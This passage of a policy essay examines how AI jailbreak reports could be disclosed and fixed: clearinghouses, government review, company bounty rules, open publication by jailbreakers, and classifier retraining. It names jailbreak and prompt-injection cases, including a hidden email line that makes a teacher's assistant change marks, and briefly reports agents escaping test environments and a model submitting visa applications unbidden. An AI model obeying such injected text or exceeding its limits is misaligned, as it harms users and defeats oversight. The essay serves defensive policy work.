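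They suspect that this fear explains some of the silence, and point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that a company was worried about lawsuits, but not that any company ignored a report for that reason, since an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

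A clearinghouse would give developers less reason to ignore jailbreak reports, because it would keep its own dated record of each one whether or not the developer replied. In court, a developer that fixed the problem promptly would probably look better than one that ignored the report. But the record might also make developers reluctant to join. Lawmakers could help by giving some legal credit to companies that fix reported jailbreaks on time, without excusing those that do nothing.

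### Objections and replies

Any open channel will attract worthless reports. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the security company JFrog had checked 55 CVE entries from one code repository and found that 54 were AI fabrications. The fake entries had still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one had received the maximum severity score of 10. A jailbreak clearinghouse that trusted written reports could easily accept fabricated ones too.

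Jailbreak reports are easier to test than many software vulnerability reports, since staff can run the prompt several times. Invented jailbreaks will fail, so experts need to review only those that work. Duplicates are a bigger problem. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that people could flood it with slightly reworded versions of the same attack, and suggested using software to group similar reports. Grouping would reduce the work, though the clearinghouse would still have to choose between cases when it ran short of experts, as CERT/CC already does.

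Another worry is that criminals or spies could steal a collection of working jailbreaks, which would be valuable to them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising flaw reports creates a target. FLARE-AI largely avoids this by not storing reports centrally, but a clearinghouse must keep prompts at least long enough to test them. Supporters of a clearinghouse can point to CERT/CC, which has handled secret software flaws for decades with few leaks from the organisations it notified. A jailbreak also loses most of its value once developers block it, so the clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by keeping embargoes short and restricting access to unfixed cases.

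Manion's doubt about a single global coordinator for software applies less to AI jailbreaks. Thousands of companies make software, but only a few develop the most capable AI models, so one office could plausibly know whom to contact at each. Open-weight models and products built on other companies' models add more organizations to contact. For those, FLARE-AI's approach of sending reports through several existing coordinators is closer to the loose network Manion preferred.

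Developers could also use coordinated disclosure to suppress criticism, by demanding an embargo on every embarrassing answer. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets a sensible limit. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses, such as those that let users get dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology. It treats most other problems with safeguards as behavioural flaws, which it handles differently from security vulnerabilities. Under a similar rule, Hana's report about poisons might qualify for an embargo, but the pupil could tell the class about the mathematics tutor without waiting.

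The most serious objection is that none of these schemes can compel a developer to fix anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves attribute Anthropic's open channel for Fable 5 to government pressure, and note that the company keeps stricter terms for weapons jailbreaks, where that pressure was weaker. Coordinated disclosure of software also began without legal force, and its deadlines worked because vendors disliked bad publicity. Publishing how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks could have a similar effect on companies that compete over safety. A company that doesn't care about its reputation for safety could ignore this, and only a regulator or a large customer is likely to change its behavior.

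## The case for a standing government review of jailbreaks

A government can restrict a model whose developer ignores jailbreak reports, which no private clearinghouse can do. It also has information about attackers that it can't share with a non-profit. Supporters of a standing review expect officials to intervene after a serious jailbreak in any case, and would prefer that they follow an established procedure.

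### What a government can add

Suppose a jailbreak gets Alder's chatbot to write working attacks on the software that controls pumps at water utilities. Alder can block the technique on its own model. It can also test the technique on other companies' public models, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. But it can't test its rivals' unreleased models or search their records to see whether anyone has already used the technique on them. A government that tests models from every leading developer could make a fuller comparison. A private clearinghouse could too if developers gave it the same access, so this is more an argument for a central office than for a government-run one.

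Intelligence is harder to replace, because Alder can't learn from its own tests whether a jailbreak would help a particular attacker. An agency may know that a hostile group has been trying to get into the utilities and has failed for lack of skill. The jailbreak would then be urgent, even if its output wouldn't impress an expert. Or the agency may know that the group already has better tools, so restricting Alder's model would mostly hurt Alder's customers.

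Somebody also has to warn the utilities. Alder probably doesn't know which ones run the software, and publicly announcing that its chatbot can attack water supplies would alert attackers too. CISA already has the job of helping to defend such networks.

Without a procedure, officials have to improvise, as they did with Fable 5. A standing office would have had to test the jailbreak before making a decision, though it could still have made a bad one.

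### An office that coordinates

People use "government review" for two different designs. In one, an agency receives reports of jailbreaks, tests them and arranges for others to fix them. In the other, the government may also decide not to tell anyone about a jailbreak.

CNAS proposes a coordinating review that CAISI and the NSA would run together, starting with monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The balance can change quickly. Anthropic's defences held off universal jailbreaks in January 2026, but in February AISI developed a stronger method for finding jailbreaks, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. An official relying on January's results would have badly overestimated the safeguards by spring.

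When a report of the water-utility jailbreak arrived, staff would reproduce it and try variants, since a technique that still works when reworded is harder to block. They would test it on other developers' models and might find that it also worked on Birch's. They would then grade it on the four CNAS axes and share the result with other agencies. Finally, they would authorise public disclosure in a form that kept the risk low.

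The government's response would depend on the grade. For a minor jailbreak, a patch might be enough. A worse one might require broader repairs to the safeguards or restricting the model to users with verified identities, and the most serious could lead to the end of public access. CNAS also wants the government to protect the likely targets, which here would mean helping the utilities secure their pumps. That would be useful even if Alder could not fix its model.

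CNAS sets no deadlines for these steps. It also doesn't explicitly require staff to tell the affected developers about the jailbreak, although they couldn't patch it otherwise. Adding one sentence that requires staff to notify Alder and Birch as soon as they reproduce the jailbreak would fill that gap. It would also prevent the coordinating office from gradually starting to keep jailbreaks for the government's use, which is a real possibility with the NSA as one of its two managers.

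An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), covers in more detail who should act on a report. It concerns dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, rather than jailbreaks. A developer might discover such an ability in a model that has no safeguards to bypass yet, but the information would travel in much the same way. Finders, including developers and independent researchers, would report to a coordinator inside the US government, who would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them.

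O'Brien and colleagues thought that no government agency was clearly responsible for several kinds of AI risk, so they wanted a named agency to lead a working group of defenders on each. In one of their examples, a developer finds that an unreleased model has a new hacking ability and works with the government to use it to strengthen critical infrastructure before release. A similar head start would help with a jailbreak, if the government review office learned of it before attackers did.

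They also wanted Congress to create the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements that President Biden had imposed by executive order in 2023. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. A coordinator established by law would have been harder to remove.

### A review that can withhold

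An equities review adds one decision to this process. After reproducing the jailbreak, agencies would debate whether to tell Alder at all, much as they do for software flaws under the VEP. If an intelligence agency persuaded the others that the jailbreak was useful, perhaps because it also worked on a foreign company's model, Alder's customers would stay exposed. A government might gain enough from secrecy to justify leaving them exposed, but neither CNAS nor O'Brien and colleagues propose a step for withholding jailbreaks.

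The government can only withhold a jailbreak that the developer doesn't already know about. If a finder like Hana, the pharmacist who found the poison jailbreak, reports to Alder and the government on the same day, officials can only decide how to help. An equities review would therefore matter mainly for jailbreaks that government staff discover, that contractors sell to the government, or that finders report only to the government.

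The first of these is becoming more likely, because federal agencies now test models before their release. Under the June executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, agencies share their assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers only "as appropriate". Agencies may well tell developers about every jailbreak they find, but the order does not require them to, and it sets out no procedure for an agency that would prefer to keep one secret.

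### Testing before release

Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials, decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified set of tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. This section of the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

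These tests could catch some jailbreaks early, especially if testers also receive the safeguards planned for the public version. But the order mainly concerns what a model can do, and its 30-day window ends before the public gets access. The Amazon report came two days after Fable 5's release. There is still no standing procedure for such a report, and Gold Eagle handles only software flaws.

The Congressional Research Service said in July that voluntary testing leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. By early August the White House had finished the voluntary framework but had not disclosed its metrics or reporting requirements, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026).

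The secrecy drew criticism from AI safety advocates. A columnist at Semafor compared it unfavourably with the testing of drugs and cars, but thought the more likely explanation was that the government did not yet have much to hide. Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, since a developer could train a model to pass them. It is harder to justify concealing what happens after a model fails, because developers and their customers need to know that to plan.

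### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic has gone further than the order requires. When the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It also promised to share the safeguards it built in response, so that officials could test them independently. It offered early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.

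Anthropic's promise to give notice of significant jailbreaks covers those that have harmed nobody, so it is the closest thing to the reporting commitment a standing review would need. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it sets no deadline in hours or days for the notice. A threshold on a shared severity scale would make the promise easier to check. The promise also binds only Anthropic, which made it when announcing the return of its models, a time when it had strong reason to please the government. Anthropic wants regulation that applies such rules equally to all frontier developers.

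### Whether companies must report a harmless jailbreak

In October the administration made a broader demand. Anthropic had told the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, about several incidents involving its models, including one in which a model under test submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. On 9 October the task force's leaders replied that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They called notification "not optional" but named no penalty for failing to disclose. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

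They did not define an incident or mention jailbreaks either. Their other demands were about helping harmed Americans, repairing damage and working with the owners of affected systems. A jailbreak that a researcher found and reported before anyone misused it has no victim and no damaged system, so the natural reading of the statement leaves it out.

The task force's plans are broader than its statement. After the task force's first official meeting on 15 October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, would build a reporting system for developers, meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. However, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so the plan did not yet require developers to use the system.

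A day later, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice that seems to point the other way. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that break its operator's limits without instruction from the operator or an adversary. Someone using a jailbreak is giving instructions, so a jailbreak alone would not qualify. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, considers the distinction important because, of the two, only a jailbreak involves a person trying to make the system misbehave.

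The same document also quotes an older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes violations of "acceptable use policies". Almost every jailbreak violates a developer's usage policy, so the definition, read literally, would cover even the pupil who talked the mathematics tutor into giving full answers. An agency that enforced it would receive more reports of such minor cases than it could handle.

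Existing reporting laws are written for events more serious than the discovery of a jailbreak. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report even breakouts, in which an AI agent escapes its test environment and attacks outside systems. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is at risk. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But all three states define such incidents narrowly, and no breakout so far has clearly qualified. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure, which a jailbreak found in a laboratory would not cause.

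As of early December 2026, no published American rule clearly requires a developer to report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody, but that may change soon. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that at a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February. To support a standing review, the standards will have to cover jailbreaks explicitly and set how serious one must be before a company reports it, because reports made only after harm would come too late to serve as an early warning.

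### The British comparison

Britain has separated testing models from the power to restrict them. AISI is part of the government's science department, and its specialists attack models before and after release, but it can't order a company to withdraw a model. It found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI disclosed in July. It also published its February research on finding jailbreaks.

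These results show outsiders that safeguards praised by their developers can fail quickly under expert attack. But the times AISI needed are not a fair way to rank companies, since a jailbreak for one company's model may have had to unblock more, or get past stricter classifiers, than a jailbreak for another's. The public also depends partly on the developers for this information. OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 finding, and the AISI result for Fable 5 appeared in Anthropic's documentation.

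AISI shows that a government body can reproduce jailbreaks and compare models without the power to shut anything down. Developers may find it easier to cooperate with such a body. But AISI's tests alone would not give Hana somewhere to send her report or warn a water utility, so a standing review would also need to do both.

The American response to the same models was uneven. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House had recently told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to some customers before others. Fable 5, by contrast, went offline for nearly three weeks over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak. GPT-5.5 cannot have received an export order in April, since CNAS describes the June order against Anthropic as the first of its kind.

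This doesn't prove that officials favoured OpenAI. A staggered release is easier to arrange before a launch than after it. The request also came amid general worry about AI and cyberattacks, so it may have been unrelated to AISI's jailbreaks, and OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses AISI reported. But if the severity of the jailbreaks had decided the response, universal jailbreaks would presumably have caused at least as much concern as an apparently narrow one. A standing review would have to explain such differences in writing, at least to the companies and to Congress.

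### Who makes the decision

A review might only make decisions that officials had already made look more respectable. CNAS accepts that its process would only give the government reliable information about the threat, and that the government would still decide what to do. An administration that wanted to punish a company could do so despite a low severity grade.

Recent events support this worry. The executive order disclaimed any authority to require licences for new models, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to require licences for two of them. The Information reports that Michael has since vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

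A written procedure still makes arbitrary decisions harder to justify. If CAISI had graded the Amazon jailbreak as minor, the Commerce Secretary would have had to explain why he was overruling his own department's testers. Congress could go further by requiring a finding of severity before any restriction, with a short emergency exception and a right of appeal. Without such a law, a president could suspend the review as easily as the VEP.

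### The NSA's two roles

The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the agency also administers the classified benchmarks. CNAS would also give the NSA joint control over jailbreak reports. But the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign computers, so it could want some jailbreaks for its own use. It might also want to keep stronger models from the public while still using them itself. No evidence suggests that the NSA has graded a model or a jailbreak with its own operations in mind, but outsiders can't check classified tests.

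The NSA should be included, because its knowledge of attackers is much of the reason for having a government review. But it should only advise, while CAISI, which has no spying operations to protect, receives the reports, keeps the records and notifies developers. The NSA could then argue that a jailbreak was more or less serious than it looked, but could not stop a report from reaching the company that had to fix the problem.

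CISA should also have a clear role, since it would probably have to deliver the warnings. But the Super Intelligence Force does not include it. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say CISA's absence could cause trouble when the task force tries to work with critical infrastructure operators.

### Whether companies would stop reporting

Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak, and within days one of Amazon's partners had lost its best product. Developers who see this may search less hard for jailbreaks or describe them vaguely. Other people who find jailbreaks may also hesitate to report them if a report meant to help could take away a tool they use every day.

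Fear of lawsuits adds to the pressure, and Hoefer observes that regulators and prosecutors could also use a candid report. At its November meeting, the task force discussed ways for infrastructure providers to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, which would help the water utility. Published accounts of the meeting mention no similar protection for developers or people who find jailbreaks. Constantin adds that the 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats expires in December.

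The danger that companies will hide jailbreaks is serious, but it comes more from unpredictable punishment than from reporting itself. A company has little reason to hide a low-severity jailbreak if it knows that reporting it will lead only to a request for a patch. The review could promise that officials wouldn't restrict a model over a jailbreak its developer had reported promptly, unless the severity passed a published threshold and the developer couldn't block the technique in time. It could treat concealed jailbreaks more harshly. The promise would mean little if officials could ignore it, which is another reason to put the review into law.

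### Models outside American control

If Anthropic's comparison tests are sound, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The American government cannot withdraw a model whose parameters people have already downloaded. If it responds to jailbreaks only by restricting American models, it may harm American defenders without slowing foreign attackers.

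But the government can still test foreign models, which would improve its decisions about domestic ones. If staff had run the Amazon task on Kimi before the June order, they could have checked whether a shutdown would deny attackers anything. When a foreign model provides the same dangerous help, the best response is usually to protect the targets. The government could tell the utilities which pump software was at risk and help them repair it, whether the attacks came from Alder's chatbot or from a model running in another country.

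## The case against treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities

Coordinated disclosure and government review both assume that somebody can fix a jailbreak once the right people know about it. Many AI companies doubt this and exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Some well-known jailbreakers object to private reporting because they think the public should see jailbreaks straight away.

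### No faulty line to repair

The library's programmer could add a missing check, but the mathematics tutor's developer has no equivalent line of code to fix. Training the tutor to resist the pupil's phrase makes it less likely to give in to that phrase and similar ones, but others may still work. A sceptic would therefore treat the pupil's report as a sample of the model's behaviour, which shows where training fell short but doesn't identify a part to replace. On this view, the remedy is a model that better recognises what to refuse, and the research and retraining needed to produce one have no natural 90-day deadline.

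OpenAI has said that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", as quoted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025). The paper also makes a comparison with spell-checkers that supports the sceptics. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter, because the tool has worked properly and the blame belongs to whoever wrote the letter. On this view, AI has mostly raised the public's expectations of toolmakers and has not created a new kind of security flaw.

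Sceptics can also argue that jailbreak disclosure could bring in more reports than reviewers can handle. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported in October that Google had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme because invalid, AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. Jailbreak reports could be even more numerous, because complaining about a chatbot's answer takes less skill than finding a real software flaw.

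### Google's reasons

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until October 2025, distinguished security vulnerabilities, where a loophole requires a fix, from abuse risks, which "are often inherent to product features". Google usually responds to an abuse risk by keeping the feature and adding protections that limit large-scale misuse. The rules excluded jailbreaks that produce prohibited content "in your own session".

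The last phrase matters because it separates jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that someone else's AI system will read. Suppose a pupil hides a sentence in an email to a teacher, and the teacher's AI assistant reads it and changes the pupil's marks. The teacher is a victim in the usual computer security sense, because an outsider has altered the teacher's data. The pupil who talked the mathematics tutor into a full solution changed only what appeared on their own screen.

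In October 2025, Google moved AI issues into a new programme with rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, but it excluded jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google did not think a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google directs users to report these issues through in-product feedback buttons because the buttons record details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

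Google (2023) had already excluded harmful uses of its AI products that other tools also make possible, such as finding a flaw that a public code scanner would catch. Anthropic's severity scale similarly gives a score of zero to a jailbreak with no capability gain. Google's exclusion alone would still allow reports of jailbreaks that give an attacker something new, but the rule about the user's own session excludes those too, however dangerous the answer is.

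OpenAI takes a less absolute position. When it launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, it excluded jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find (OpenAI 2026). But it may pay case by case for other flaws that lead directly to harm and can be fixed in discrete steps. It also runs private programmes for particular dangers, and now offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. OpenAI may be paying partly to measure those safeguards, but the offer is still hard to reconcile with the idea that individual jailbreaks are useful only as product feedback.

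### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues studied how common such exclusions are among 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from lists kept by Gartner, a technology research firm. They searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the web for a way to report security flaws. They then classified what the policies included and excluded, and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

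They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36 per cent. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent of the whole sample, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The figures for particular flaws come from the still smaller number of policies that took a position on each one:

| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
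| Model extraction (stealing a model's design or parameters) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false answers) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The 27 per cent for jailbreaks is therefore three out of eleven. About 1 per cent of all 264 companies expressly accepted jailbreak reports, but most of the others had not refused them either. Piao and colleagues class 115 companies as silent, meaning that they take security reports but do not address AI. Some of these may accept AI flaws under their general terms. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy does not mention AI. The researchers could not see private programmes, and they finished collecting policies before OpenAI launched its safety bounty and Anthropic opened its channel for Fable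 5 jailbreaks.

Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem could not be reliably reproduced. Only two said they could not patch it, although the most interesting objection in theory is that a model has no faulty line of code to repair. The objection about impact would not apply to a jailbreak that produced a working attack on a water utility.

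Prompt injection is also a problem for the sceptics, because it too exploits what a model has learned and often can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Willison (2026) quotes researchers who expect defence against it to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models get better at telling who is speaking to them. Yet most policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it. Because these attacks don't always work, OpenAI requires that an attack on someone else's AI agent succeed at least half the time. A company could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks. The main difference between the two in these policies seems to be that prompt injection harms the company's own customers, while a jailbreak may harm people who have never used the product.

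### The argument for open publication

Jailbreakers who publish their methods are less interested in how companies classify them. The most prominent is the anonymous hacker Pliny the Liberator, who started an online community in May 2023 where jailbreakers could pool their strategies, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Pliny and a colleague, John V, also lead a collective of 28 hackers called BT6. Latent Space's podcast interview with the two, *Jailbreaking AGI*, sums up the group's attitude to paid work as "if you can't open-source the data, we're not interested".

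They regard model safeguards as "security theater" that restricts ordinary users and does little for safety. Open-weight models are close behind the restricted ones, so in their view locking down a model only delays a determined attacker. They would rather protect the physical world and the wider system around the model, and do the research in public. Pliny declined to compete for a $30,000 prize in an Anthropic jailbreak contest, and the pair complained of software faults, bad judging, changing rules and a lack of open data.

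Publishing jailbreaks has benefits that private reporting lacks. A school choosing an AI mathematics tutor can learn from a public jailbreak that the safeguards are weaker than advertised. Other researchers can repeat the test, and the developer can't hide the result. The agreement for Anthropic's weapons bounty, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones". That embargo can last forever, which is much worse for the public than a 90-day software embargo.

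Reporting can also fail when a finder works with an established coordinator. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article from a Greek news site, reports a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still works and that the company does not answer emails about it. In July, the researcher and partners from Carnegie Mellon's CERT had described several ways past the safeguards. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may have judged the jailbreak unimportant. But a finder who has waited five months for a reply has some reason to try embarrassing the company instead.

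The argument is also political. After listening to another interview with Pliny, Downes (2025) asked whether safeguards censor the people who use AI, and what part governments, schools and the public should have in designing them. If a company decides in private both which questions its chatbot will refuse and whether anyone may discuss gaps in those refusals, the public has little basis for objecting to either decision.

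### When a jailbreak helps an attacker

These arguments are most persuasive when the jailbreak does little harm, and much less persuasive when the answers could help somebody carry out an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The reports show that dangerous people are looking for jailbreaks that work, but not how much the chatbots helped them.

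An attacker who gets past a current model's safeguards can expect to get most of its ability. Sceptics used to have good reason to argue that a jailbroken model might be too damaged to be much use. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave discusses research from ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking a model trained to refuse mathematics problems reduced its accuracy by up to 92 per cent. But more recent work at Anthropic found that this "jailbreak tax" had almost disappeared in newer models.

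Google considers whose session a jailbreak affects, but that test misses this danger because the person who asks a chatbot for a poison is not the one it harms. Google's feedback buttons also leave no room to describe the technique, which a safety team would need to know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found that a separate form for illegal content carried a warning that Google might take no action. Google is right that its engineers need the model version and the context, but FLARE-AI's form already has fields for the version and session identifiers.

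Publishing a jailbreak immediately gives the method to everyone, including attackers who could not have found it themselves. Sometimes open-weight models will soon offer the same help anyway, and then publication does little harm. But "soon" may still mean several months, and defenders can use that time to repair the systems an attacker would target.

Publication does not always inform people accurately, either. SecurityWeek reported that after one researcher published a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Readers had to choose between the researcher's screenshots and the company's account of its own records. An independent tester with access to the model could have told them more than either. The best arguments for openness mostly support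 publishing a general account, as Hana would, and none requires releasing the prompt on the first day.

### Words and facts

Part of this dispute is about what "vulnerability" means. Most jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities if the word means a mistake in code that a patch removes, but they are if it means any weakness that lets somebody defeat a protection. The definition doesn't change how dangerous a jailbreak is, and a developer could accept reports of serious jailbreaks through a safety programme without calling them vulnerabilities.

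The definition of "jailbreak" is similarly unclear. Willison agreed with Moussouris that it was absurd to treat Amazon's work with Fable 5 as a jailbreak, while Anthropic accepted that the work had bypassed a safeguard. They could disagree about what to call the work even if they agreed on everything the model had produced.

Calling jailbreaks vulnerabilities still has consequences. A researcher's legal protection may depend on whether a company's policy covers jailbreaks, and officials who hear "vulnerability" may expect a patch that ends the problem.

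Other disagreements are factual, and evidence could settle them. One is whether developers can block a reported technique before an embargo runs out. Another is whether a given answer helps an attacker beyond what other tools offer, which Anthropic's comparison tests were a first attempt to measure. A third is whether publicity makes developers fix jailbreaks faster. So far, the statistical evidence on that comes only from ordinary software.

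Definitions and evidence alone can't settle Downes's question about who should decide what a chatbot refuses. Two people could agree on both and still disagree about how much a private company should decide for its users.

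## Can a jailbreak be fixed before an embargo ends?

An embargo protects people only if a fix arrives before it ends. Project Zero's records show that software vendors fix about 97 per cent of its reports in time. Nobody has published similar records for jailbreaks, so the evidence comes from one well-documented repair, a few experiments, and the speed at which testers break new safeguards.

### What counts as a fix

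Suppose Hana's report about poisons reaches Alder, which runs its chatbot on its own computers. Alder can respond fastest without changing the model, by suspending the accounts that have used her technique or by answering questions about toxicology only for customers whose identity it has checked. Anthropic restricts access this way permanently. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use the safeguarded Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine must apply for Mythos. Restricting access works even if Alder's engineers don't understand why the jailbreak succeeds, but nurses and chemistry students lose a useful service.

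Retraining a classifier takes more work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution" of written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Anthropic uses the rules to generate large amounts of artificial training data, so engineers can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples. Alder could do the same for Hana's technique, then test the new classifier on harmless questions before installing it.

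Alder can also give the chatbot itself more refusal training. That changes the model everyone uses, so Alder has to check that the model's other abilities haven't suffered, and may have to hold the improvement for the next release. The gains can be large. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber-jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, since a technique that failed on one model may work on the next.

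All these fixes reach users faster than a software patch. Project Zero waits 30 days after a timely patch so that users can install it, but when Alder updates its hosted chatbot, every user has the new version at once. However, a jailbreak fix is usually less complete. Alder's new classifier will recognise Hana's wording and many similar ones but may still miss others. Alder can therefore report only the share of attempts the classifier blocks, which depends heavily on which attempts Alder tests.

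### The Fable 5 repair

The fix for the Amazon jailbreak was a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts the 99 per cent figure is based on, or a separate figure for reworded versions of the technique.

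Anthropic has not said how long the training took. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and the government lifted its controls on 30 June, so the repair took at most three weeks, including the further changes that officials reportedly demanded after the first attempt. That is well within CERT/CC's 45 days. But Anthropic's best product was offline for most of that time, and the company had doubled the team working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. A developer with less pressure or a smaller team might take much longer.

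The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Even before the shutdown, users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8, so the user normally gets a weaker answer instead of none. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) recalls that many users thought the model was less intelligent when it returned. An outside benchmarking company found that the model was the same but that the hardest tasks were going to Opus 4.8.

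The next version provides a better measure of the lost performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and paddo notes that the cyber safeguards caused the loss on tasks unrelated to hacking. The gap reflects all of those safeguards together, so we don't know how much of it comes from the Amazon fix.

Developers can narrow a broad block later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. A developer facing a dangerous jailbreak could likewise block broadly in the first days and more precisely some weeks later. The embargo would have to last only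 until the broad block worked.

### Learning from a single example

A private report often gives the developer only one working jailbreak. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough to block a whole family of similar jailbreaks. They gave the defences as few as one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers used the imitations, along with harmless questions, to retrain a classifier that checked requests before they reached the chatbot.

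The best method cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three chatbots. On variants the classifier had not seen, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. With these reductions, a jailbreak that originally worked half the time would work about 0.2 per cent of the time in its reported form and about 3 per cent of the time in a new variant. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless questions than before.

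Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks across both sets still succeeded about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when they used the full set of imitations. One careful report may therefore be enough to produce a useful fix, which is encouraging for coordinated disclosure. The result also supports the idea of a clearinghouse that shares examples securely, because Birch could train on imitations of a jailbreak that Hana found on Alder's chatbot.

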